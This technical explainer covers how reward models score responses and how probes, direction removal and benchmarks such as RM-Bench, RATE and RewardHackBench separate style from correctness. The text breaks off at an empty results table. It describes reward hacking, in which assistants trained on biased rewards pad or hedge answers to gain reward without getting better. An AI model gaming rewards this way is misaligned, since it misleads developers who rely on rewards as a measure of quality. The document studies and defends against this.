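# Probing and patching reward model hidden states to separate style from content

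## What a reward model computes and where style could enter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers of chat assistants train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a popular way to train these assistants, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn higher rewards. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mentions other uses, such as automated red-teaming, data filtering and best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

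In each of these uses, the reward model passes on only a number. If that number rises with length as well as quality, the assistant drifts towards long answers, even when the extra words don't help anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the assistant's rewards go up without its answers getting better. A developer can't tell from the number alone how much of it came from length, but looking inside the reward model is one way to find out.

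### From preferences to a loss

The labels used to train a reward model are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, found that its labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that its reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers who had not contributed to the training data.

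Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response y₊ that the labeller chose and the response y₋ that the labeller rejected. Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The function σ turns it into the probability that a labeller picks y₊, so a margin of 0 means 50%, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 2 about 88%.

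The loss depends only on the margin, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), and a reward of 4.5 means little on its own. Margins from different models are also on different scales. Nadaf (2026), who presents *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing the internals of reward models, measured average margins of 4.5 to 9.4 on one open model and 0.02 to 0.10 on another. Comparing a "length effect" across models therefore requires rescaling it first.

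The loss also has no term for the labeller's reason. Suppose labellers tend to pick longer responses because they tend to be more complete. A network can then lower its loss by tracking completeness, length, or some mixture, and the loss alone won't distinguish between these. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that two known biases may arise this way: length may act as a stand-in for comprehensiveness, and bulleted or numbered lists may be overrepresented among the responses that annotators liked. It also lists a bias toward vagueness, meaning broad statements that mention many points without settling any of them. The two proposed origins are conjectures about training data, but they are compatible with the loss.

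### From text to a score

Most open reward models are language models with a new last layer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a language model, removed the layer that produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number. Companies keep many of their reward models private, so the evidence about reward model internals comes from models with published weights.

A reward model's tokenizer splits the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total kept at each token position through the network. Each layer adds to the total twice. Attention first brings in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the two models in Nadaf's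 experiments, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers, so its residual stream receives 64 additions after the embedding.

Such a network reads from left to right, which means that only the last token has the whole response behind it. The network takes the residual stream at that token, rescales it in a final normalisation step, and passes the result to the reward head. Call that result h, the last hidden state. The head is one linear map:

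r = w·h + b

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The margin between two responses to the same prompt is w·(h₁ − h₂), because b cancels.

The last layer is unusually easy to analyze because a response affects the reward only through the dot product of w and h. Shifting h by a vector d changes the reward by exactly w·d, so a shift orthogonal to w leaves the reward unchanged. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,095 independent directions are orthogonal to w, so the hidden state has plenty of room for information that doesn't affect the reward.

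An ordinary language model's last layer maps the hidden state to a score for every token in the vocabulary, some 50,000 numbers in Nadaf's comparison, so the analyst must first choose which word, or which contrast between words, to explain. In a reward model, training has already fixed the one direction in the hidden state that determines the score. Preference data also come in pairs, as most comparison methods require.

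Because the residual stream is a sum, the reward can be split into one term for the embedding, one for each attention and MLP output, and b. The final normalisation divides the vector by its overall size, which depends on all the terms together, so the split adds up only if the analyst holds that divisor at its value for the response in question. A component's term is also not the amount of reward that would be lost without the component, because the outputs of later layers depend on what earlier layers wrote. Nadaf keeps the two quantities separate throughout because they can differ greatly.

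### Features as directions

Most of the methods in this field rest on the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, defines it as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to linear directions in a model's activation space. If the hypothesis holds for hedging, adding "I think" and "possibly" to an answer moves h by roughly the same vector v, whatever the answer's topic. An analyst can then measure hedging by how far h extends along v, and remove it by subtracting that component.

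*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simplified mathematical model in which hidden concepts generate text, and proves that next-token training and the implicit bias of gradient descent together push those concepts towards linear representations. A reward model starts from weights trained to predict the next token, so linear style features are plausible there too. The result doesn't guarantee any particular feature, because the proof covers an idealised setting and the reward model then goes through a different kind of training.

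Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A feature may be a displacement (the vector v by which hedging moves h), a readout (a set of weights that recovers hedging from h), or one term in a sum that makes up h. In code, a displacement and a readout are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but they behave differently under a change of coordinates. Some features also need more than one dimension, such as days of the week and months of the year, which can form circles.

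The distinction matters here because the reward head w is itself a readout. If v is the displacement that hedging causes, then w·v is the resulting change in reward. This value is the same whatever coordinates are used for the space, but the angle between w and v depends on how lengths are measured. "This much hedging lowers the reward by 0.3" is therefore a more robust claim than "the hedging direction lies at 80 degrees to the head".

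Fein and colleagues use the hypothesis as a first approximation. They remove one direction per bias and sort the biases by whether the removal helps. In their scheme, a bias that responds to removal need not be strictly linear. That seems a sensible standard for engineering work, although it leaves open what the network represents.

### Style and content

Style and content have no clean boundary in ordinary language, so experimenters define them by what they can vary. Content here means whether the answer is correct. Style means any feature of a response that can change without affecting correctness, such as length, tone, hedging or Markdown formatting. "The answer is 51" and "I'm fairly unsure, but it might be 51" differ in style, and replacing 51 with 52 changes the content. A contrast pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one such feature. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and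 colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat in which replacing the correct physics term with a wrong one lowered the reward by 0.01, while lengthening the wrong answer raised it by 0.19.

Under this definition, Fein and colleagues require only that length make no difference to the reward between equally correct answers, so that wordiness or brevity alone never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The reward may still vary with length across all responses.

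Some style preferences are legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats style as closely tied to the information itself. The methods here address only whether the reward includes a given preference, not whether it should.

### Encoded, separately encoded, used

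Three questions organise the work.

- Is a style feature encoded in the hidden state? A linear probe, which is a linear classifier or direction fitted to hidden states, answers this by trying to recover the feature from h.
- Is it encoded separately from correctness? Researchers compare the style direction with the correctness direction, and check whether correctness survives when they remove the style direction.
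- Does the reward depend on it? Interventions answer this: nulling deletes the part of h that lies along a direction, activation patching copies an internal activation from one response's forward pass into another's, and in both cases the experimenter measures the change in reward.

A toy case shows why an answer to the first question doesn't settle the last, though people often assume it does. Let h have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Attach two heads to h, both with b = 0.

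| Response | h | Reward with w = (1, 0) | Reward with w = (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, long | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |

The two models have identical hidden states, so a probe recovers length with 100% accuracy in both. With the head (1, 0), length has no effect on the reward, but with the head (1, 1.5), a long wrong answer gets a higher reward than a short correct one. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't show whether length affects a model's reward.

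The toy example also shows why it matters that length and correctness are encoded separately. Suppose lengthening a response moves h by (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), so the length direction runs partly along the correctness axis. Under the head (1, 0), every long response gains 0.6. Deleting the part of h along (0.6, 0.8) removes that gain but also shrinks the margin between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to 0.64.

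All this holds at the last layer, where only w follows. In a middle layer, a length signal orthogonal to w can still affect the reward after later layers transform it.

Hidden states in real reward models seem to hold information that the head leaves unused. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted a new linear layer whose 19 outputs predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network, the gate, weights each output according to the prompt. The resulting model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The original model scored 83.6. The new head and gate learned from additional data, so the gain doesn't measure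 only what the old head missed. But they could use only what the frozen layers already computed.

Most of the 19 outputs correlated strongly with verbosity, and the gate could not cancel this because its weights are never negative. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each output, choosing the multiple so that the correlation was zero on a reference dataset.

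ArmoRM is the main variant on the single linear head. No single vector w applies to all inputs, so Nadaf uses the average of the 19 weight vectors as an approximation for aggregate analyses. The gate depends only on the prompt, so a contrast pair of responses to the same prompt shares the same gate weights. The margin between them is still the dot product of a single vector with h₁ − h₂, though that vector changes from prompt to prompt.

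## Response pairs that change style but not correctness

The methods in later sections all start from pairs of responses, and they can't separate a style feature from anything else that regularly changes with it. The difference-of-means direction, for example, is the normalised difference between the average hidden states of two groups, such as long and short answers. Suppose that lengthening answer i moves its hidden state by v + uᵢ, where v is the effect of length and uᵢ is the effect of everything else that changed. Over many pairs, the average shift approaches v + ū, where ū is the mean of the uᵢ. Random changes cancel out in this average, but consistent ones remain. If the longer answers usually contain an extra worked step, the "length direction" is partly an extra-step direction, however many pairs of the same kind are added.

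Comparing answers that people happened to write is riskier still. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) imagine a dataset in which negative reviews also contain more typos. The difference in average reward between positive and negative reviews then includes the penalty for typos, so it can be large even if sentiment doesn't affect the reward. Researchers build their own pairs to avoid this problem.

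### A two-by-two example

The simplest complete design has four responses to one prompt: correct and incorrect answers, each in two styles. The rewards below are invented.

| | Plain | Verbose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Incorrect | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Correctness raises the reward by 2.0 for the plain answers (3.0 − 1.0) and by 0.6 for the verbose ones (2.2 − 1.6), so the average correctness effect is 1.3. Verbosity lowers the reward of the correct answer by 0.8 and raises that of the incorrect answer by 0.6, so the average style effect is −0.1. These opposite effects nearly cancel, so the average hides how much this reward model reacts to verbosity.

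The interaction is the difference between the two style effects, −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4, which is larger in magnitude than the average correctness effect. An assistant in training would gain 0.6 reward by padding the answers it gets wrong and lose 0.8 by padding the ones it gets right.

Accuracy doesn't reflect this either. Both correct answers outscore both incorrect ones, so the reward model gets every comparison right. But the margin is smaller for the verbose pair, which lowers the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller picks the correct answer from 88% for the plain pair to about 65%.

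If verbosity moved the last hidden state by the same vector v for correct and incorrect answers, it would change both rewards by w·v, and the interaction between verbosity and correctness would be zero. A nonzero interaction therefore means that verbosity moves the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers differently, so a single direction averaged over both will not describe either very well.

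### RM-Bench: three styles and nine comparisons

RM-Bench extends the grid to three styles. Liu and colleagues collected 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and a prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences then got it to insert a factual error. Human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o several times per problem and kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

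In the safety part, the incorrect answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies, so the correct and incorrect answers to harmful requests come from different sources, and a reward model could partly be distinguishing those sources.

GPT-4o's default answers are detailed and use Markdown. The researchers had it remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Three correct and three incorrect answers give nine comparisons per prompt:

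- Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style.
- Easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

Random guessing would score 50% on each. In the original 2024 results, the reward model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on Hard. It scored 28.4% on the Hard comparisons for maths and 30.7% on those for code, so in these subjects it usually preferred the wrong answer when that answer had the more elaborate style.

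The strongest models have since passed those scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 86.5% on Hard for an 8-billion-parameter successor trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and 93.5% for an experimental version that also uses discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Both figures are the developer's own. *Open Rubric System* (2026) and *Skill-RM* (2026) both list an overall average of 92.8% for the first model, probably repeating the developer's measurement.

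| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Other reward models still have this problem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B and trained on an unmodified older Skywork dataset scored 42.4% on Hard. A change to the training data raised that to 52.6%, while Easy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on the Hard set and found averages from 44.4% to 69.4%. Accuracy varied widely between domains. RM-Mistral, which had the lowest average, was right on 16.5% of the chat comparisons and 88.6% of those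 where the correct answer refuses a harmful request.

Hard accuracy is best read alongside Easy accuracy, because a model biased towards short, plain answers will do well on Hard due to their style rather than their correctness. Among the 20 leading models of 2024, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest Hard accuracy, at 69.4%, but its Easy accuracy was only 57.5%.

Style changes answer length much more in chat than in code. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with Markdown, a roughly tenfold difference between the shortest and longest. The corresponding averages for code are 503, 628 and 664, a difference of about a third at most. Lengths aren't perfectly matched within a style either, since incorrect chat answers in detailed plain text average 406 tokens, compared with 351 for correct ones.

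Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models' RM-Bench scores predict how well assistants trained with those models perform on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 for the earlier RewardBench. That is encouraging, but it rests on four reward models that share a base model and a training recipe. RM-Bench also covers only two style features, length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without an explanation, a bias that none of the benchmark's nine comparisons measures.

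### Lengthened maths answers and a fixed hedge

Fein and colleagues used a smaller design based on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths word problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, checked the final answers, and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. These solutions are called "concise" only because they were not lengthened. The correct ones average 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context but the same answer. These verbose correct solutions average 477 words.

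The test compares each correct version, concise and verbose, with the incorrect solution. A reward model without a length bias would score both versions above the incorrect solution equally often. A reward model from AllenAI scored the concise version higher 81.2% of the time and the verbose one 56.2%. For DeBERTa, an older and smaller reward model, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%. Its accuracy was no better than chance at ordinary length and rose only because of the extra words.

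Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores highly on RM-Bench, dropped from 75.2% to 67.7%. Its Easy score of 97.0% on RM-Bench shows no comparable penalty for long answers. The two tests use different problems, answers written by different models, and different ways of adding length, so a length bias measured on one set of pairs may not carry over to another.

The triplet omits the verbose incorrect answer. In the invented example above, a triplet would show that verbosity lowers a correct answer's score by 0.8, but not that it raises an incorrect answer's score by 0.6. The length direction that Fein and colleagues compute from these solutions has the same limitation, because it compares only correct answers. When they subtract that direction from the hidden states of incorrect answers, which a later section covers, they assume that length affects those hidden states in the same way.

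Their hedging pairs fill all four cells. Each response either states "The answer is" followed by the answer, or begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The answer itself is correct or incorrect, and the questions come from four datasets. Writing C for correct, I for incorrect and U for the expression of uncertainty, the ranking they want is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging should lower the reward for a correct answer a little and raise the reward for an incorrect one a little. If "verbose" is relabelled as "hedged", the invented rewards in the grid fit this pattern: 3.0 for correct and unhedged, 2.2 for correct and hedged, 1.6 for incorrect and hedged, and 1.0 for incorrect and unhedged. Whether an interaction is a fault therefore depends on the feature, and somebody has to decide that before looking at the rewards.

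The reward models' rankings were far from this one. On the maths questions, the four newer models rewarded the hedged wrong answer more than the blunt wrong answer in 0.7% to 5.6% of cases. Across all five models, adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average.

A fixed hedging prefix avoids unintended edits by a rewriting model, but every pair then differs by the same seven words. A direction fitted to these pairs could represent uncertainty, that phrase, the first person, or slightly longer answers. Only tests on other kinds of hedging can distinguish these possibilities. The prefix also shifts the position of every later word, which complicates activation patching.

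### RewardHackBench: matched length, damaged substance

RewardHackBench instead tries to keep length and structure fixed while making the substance worse. It consists of 1,203 pairs, each with a good "gold" response and a worse "hacked" one that a reward model may still score highly. Liu, Bo and colleagues created 784 of them for law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and gold responses, using model-written examples and existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold response to introduce one failure, such as an unsupported authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a reversed burden. Three US law students reviewed the results under attorney supervision.

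In this professional part, hacked responses have on average 1.01 times as many words as the gold ones, so a general bias toward longer or shorter responses can't make a reward model do well or badly. The match is looser in tokens, the units the network processes. Across eight reward models, the average length of the hacked responses ranged from 5 tokens shorter than the gold ones to 20 tokens longer. The length matching doesn't apply to the remaining 419 pairs, which come from an earlier benchmark, LLMBar, and include polished answers with flaws and answers to a related but different question.

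All eight models preferred the gold response in most of the held-out pairs, with averages between 67.5% and 84.1%, but their weaknesses were very uneven. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest single score in the benchmark, preferring the gold response in only 21.4% of "hedge stripping" pairs, in which the hacked response drops appropriate caveats.

Whether hedging counts as style or content depends on the experimenter's definition. Fein and colleagues treat a hedge before a short factual answer as style, while the attorneys treat a missing caveat in legal advice as an error of substance. Both definitions are reasonable, but Fein and colleagues would want a reward model to react less to hedging words, and the attorneys would want it to react more. The difference between gold and hacked hidden states therefore also mixes style with correctness by design, so anyone who removes that difference from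 a reward model, as HARVE does, has to check how the removal affects correctness.

### What else a rewrite changes

Adding explanation to a response also adds claims, which may be false. In one of RM-Bench's code examples, the task is to round halves away from zero, and the incorrect answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which doesn't do this. The concise version only uses the function, while the detailed version also falsely states that it rounds halves away from zero. A reward model that penalised the detailed version more heavily would be responding to content. The same can happen with the lengthened maths solutions if the rewriting model introduces a wrong step but still reaches the right answer.

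A summary that cuts a chat answer from 351 tokens to 40 has to leave out information, and a reader may reasonably want some of it. Because the longer answer in such a pair is also more complete, preferring it isn't necessarily a bias, even though both answers are free of errors.

Human ratings suggest that it is hard to change one feature at a time. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated response pairs intended to differ only in how well they fit a particular user's wishes. Annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5, and after revisions the chosen ones averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for personal fit, against 1.44 to 1.49 for the rejected ones. The ratings support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that personal fit is the main difference, but the chosen responses also scored higher on helpfulness (4.89 to 4.97, against 4.30 to 4.55) and factuality (4.94 to 4.99, against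 4.55 to 4.72).

Language models also make incidental changes to whatever they rewrite, such as adding phrases they use often, tidying the formatting and correcting the spelling. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o flip the sentiment of responses and then flip it back. The rewards from ArmoRM did not return to their original distribution, as they would have if GPT-4o had changed only sentiment.

Rewriting can confound a comparison when the two responses have been edited differently. In the GSM8K length contrast, the concise solution is a first attempt and the verbose one is a rewrite. In the professional part of RewardHackBench, GPT-5-mini rewrote every hacked response but not the gold ones, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect its editing. This is less of a problem in RM-Bench when correct and incorrect answers are compared in the same style, because both went through the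 same style edits. Comparisons across styles are more exposed, because the Markdown version had no style edit, the plain version had one, and the concise version had two.

### RATE: rewriting twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, handles the signature by comparing responses that both carry it. It estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the reward would change on average if a response gained some feature and everything else about it stayed the same. For a feature such as length, the procedure is as follows.

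1. Label each response in a dataset as having the feature (long) or lacking it (short).
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each response to the opposite state and to change nothing else. A long response becomes short, and a short one becomes long.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result back to the original state, again changing nothing else.
4. Score the first and second rewrites with the reward model, and ignore the reward of the original.
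5. For each response, subtract the reward of the short rewrite from the reward of the long rewrite.
6. Average these differences over the responses that began long, then over those that began short, and combine the two averages in proportion to the size of each group.

The two averages in the last step are worth reporting separately, because shortening long answers and lengthening short ones may not affect the reward equally.

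One of the paper's examples tests whether a reward model's score depends on a film review starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. The researchers added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. One such review received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, while the corrected comparison, between the two rewrites, gives 0.

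The reward can be written as A + B, where A depends on the feature of interest and on properties the rewriter never changes, such as topic, and B depends on properties it may change by accident, such as spelling. Comparing an original with its first rewrite gives the true effect plus B(original) − B(first rewrite), a difference that doesn't average to zero if rewriting systematically improves spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect plus B(second rewrite) − B(first rewrite), a difference that averages to zero if the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions.

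The proof assumes that accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions under which the method works, without claiming that they always hold.

RATE did well in tests where the researchers knew roughly what the answer should be. As they added more typos to the reviews starting with a vowel, the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites became increasingly negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should depend little on it. The single-rewrite estimate was nearly as good in this test, but unlike RATE's, it drifted as they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data.

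On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the raw averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. The evidence is weaker here because nobody knows the true effect, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The method is cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Length is also where the first assumption looks most doubtful, because a model adds explanation when asked to lengthen an answer and removes it when asked to shorten one. This change in content depends on the direction of the rewrite, so the second rewrite doesn't cancel it. RATE can remove the effect of GPT-4o's spelling corrections from a length estimate, but the estimate still combines the effect of length with the effect of any content the rewriter added or cut. Experimenters can reduce the change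 in content by asking for repetition or filler instead of detail, but they then test a kind of long answer that people seldom write.

RATE's output is also an average. If equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers behaved like the invented grid, a perfect run would return −0.1. The experimenter has to run RATE separately on correct and incorrect answers to find the −0.8 and the +0.6.

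## Linear probes: what the hidden states encode

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state can separate two groups of responses. To build one for hedging, a researcher runs hedged and unhedged responses through the reward model, saves a hidden state for each, and labels the hedged ones 1 and the unhedged ones 0. The researcher then looks for weights that give the hedged responses higher sums, leaving the reward model unchanged.

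### Fitting a probe

There are two common ways to choose the weights. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a response has the feature:

P(feature | h) = σ(u·h + c)

Here u is a list of weights, c is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry loss. Training adjusts u and c to make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means direction needs no training:

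p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

In this formula, μ₊ is the average hidden state of the responses with the feature, μ₋ is the average for those without it, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The probe's score for a response is p·h. Fein and colleagues build their interventions on the direction p, citing the AxBench benchmark, in which this way of computing a direction was the best method for detecting concepts.

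Researchers usually report a probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen response with the feature higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common the feature is.

The two kinds of probe can find different directions. Suppose h has two coordinates. Hedging adds 1 to the first, and the topic of the prompt adds the same number t to both, so h = (s + t, t), where s is 1 for a hedged response and 0 otherwise. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 0), because hedged and unhedged responses differ by that much on average. Scores along this direction mix hedging with topic, and if t is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the AUC is only 0.68. Logistic regression can instead find the weights (1, −1), which subtract the topic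 and recover s exactly, for an AUC of 1. In the terms used earlier, the difference of means estimates a displacement, the change hedging makes to h, while logistic regression estimates a readout, the direction that best detects hedging.

The 0.68 also depends on comparing responses across prompts. Two responses to the same prompt share the same t, so in the example the first coordinate alone always ranks the hedged one higher. Reward models mostly rank responses to a single prompt, and an AUC pooled over prompts can understate how well h separates them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a generative model. Early in the model's reasoning, adding its hidden states to question difficulty and other simple predictors did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions, but the hidden states still separated two answers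 to the same question.

The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token. Fein and colleagues use the hidden state h that the reward head receives, which comes from the last layer at the last token that isn't padding (filler that evens out the lengths of texts processed together). Researchers studying generative models often fit a separate probe at each layer. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, picks the layer with the highest AUC on a development set and reports results on different questions.

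The best layer to probe is sometimes earlier than the last. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed the upper layers of Qwen3-4B, a generative model, and found a shallow peak at layer 30 of 36. He suggests that the final layers specialise in predicting the next token, which a reward model doesn't do. In the only available comparison of reward model layers, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tried four layers in each of two models, and the last layer gave the best probes in both. Probing the last layer also lets researchers compare the probe direction directly with w.

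Finally, the probe needs a test on new prompts. When each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are fewer than 4,096 responses, logistic regression can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A random split of the responses isn't enough, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If many wrong solutions to one maths problem end in "52", a probe can learn to recognise that number in training and then score well by spotting it in the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four.

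### Removing a direction and probing again

A high AUC doesn't show how many directions carry the feature. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 to remove protected attributes from text representations, tests this by deleting one direction at a time:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the hidden states and record its AUC.
2. Scale the classifier's weight vector to length 1, and call it u.
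3. Replace every hidden state h with h − (u·h)u, which has no component along u.
4. Fit a new classifier to the changed hidden states and record its AUC.
5. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance.

If removing one direction lowers the AUC to about 0.5, that direction held nearly all the information a linear classifier could use. Fein and colleagues removed one direction in each of five reward models, using logistic regression on the last hidden states. The table gives the AUC before and after removal.

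| Feature | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.996 → 0.509 | 0.999 → 0.587 | 1.000 → 0.655 | 1.000 → 0.770 |
| Hedging | 0.812 → 0.525 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 1.000 → 0.516 |
| Answer position | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.889 → 0.511 |
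| Model-specific style | 0.732 → 0.537 | 0.659 → 0.536 | 0.669 → 0.621 | 0.723 → 0.535 | 0.850 → 0.534 |
| Sycophancy | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.566 → 0.511 |

The near-perfect scores for length and hedging are unsurprising, since a word count would separate most of the length pairs and a text search would find every hedge. It's more surprising that some models score as low as 0.812 and 0.869 on hedging, because this means a linear probe at the last token can't always reliably detect even a fixed phrase at the start of a short answer.

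Answer position is where an option appears in a list, such as A to D in a multiple-choice question. Because it has more than two values, the table gives the best result from classifiers that each separate one position from the rest.

Length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is the exception among the simpler features, with an AUC still at 0.770 after one removal. Fein and colleagues suggest that this small model encodes length along several directions. That may be right, but the two-coordinate example shows another possible cause. Hedging in that example moves h along (1, 0) only. INLP removes the classifier's direction, (1, −1), and what remains is proportional to s + 2t. A new classifier can still use this to detect hedging, with an AUC of 0.6. So a feature can remain detectable after one round of INLP even when it moves every hidden state by the same vector.

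Removing the difference-of-means direction would leave no such residue on the data used to compute it. The two group averages differ by μ₊ − μ₋, which points along p, so removing the component along p makes them equal. The best-fitting logistic regression then gives every response the same score, and the AUC is 0.5. On new data the averages will match only approximately, and a non-linear classifier might still find a difference. Because Fein and colleagues correct rewards using the difference of means, the second number in each cell doesn't directly measure what their correction leaves behind.

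The classifier for model-specific style is meant to detect whether a response resembles the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues say a single direction doesn't capture this feature, but their figures are less clear-cut. The AUC starts at 0.659 to 0.850, lower than for length, and removing one direction reduces it to 0.534 to 0.621. In three of the five models, this remaining AUC is closer to chance than the one for length.

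The sycophancy test differs in that the assistant agrees with the user in both groups, and the classifier has to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one. It mostly fails, with a starting AUC of 0.491 to 0.771. Fein and colleagues infer that both kinds of agreement share a direction, which is part of their case for treating sycophancy as resistant to linear correction. But the test comes closer to testing whether h encodes the truth of the answer the assistant endorsed. It doesn't measure how well a probe can separate agreement from disagreement.

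### MRMBench: probes as a benchmark

Huo and colleagues use probes to evaluate reward models. Their benchmark, MRMBench, uses rated responses from two existing datasets to cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version merges the original ratings into two classes, and the hard version has three. For correctness, the easy version counts 0 to 2 as incorrect and 3 or 4 as correct. For each quality, they freeze the reward model, train a linear classifier on the last hidden states of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses, and report its accuracy on about 1,000 others.

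These are some of the results from the easy version, in per cent:

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
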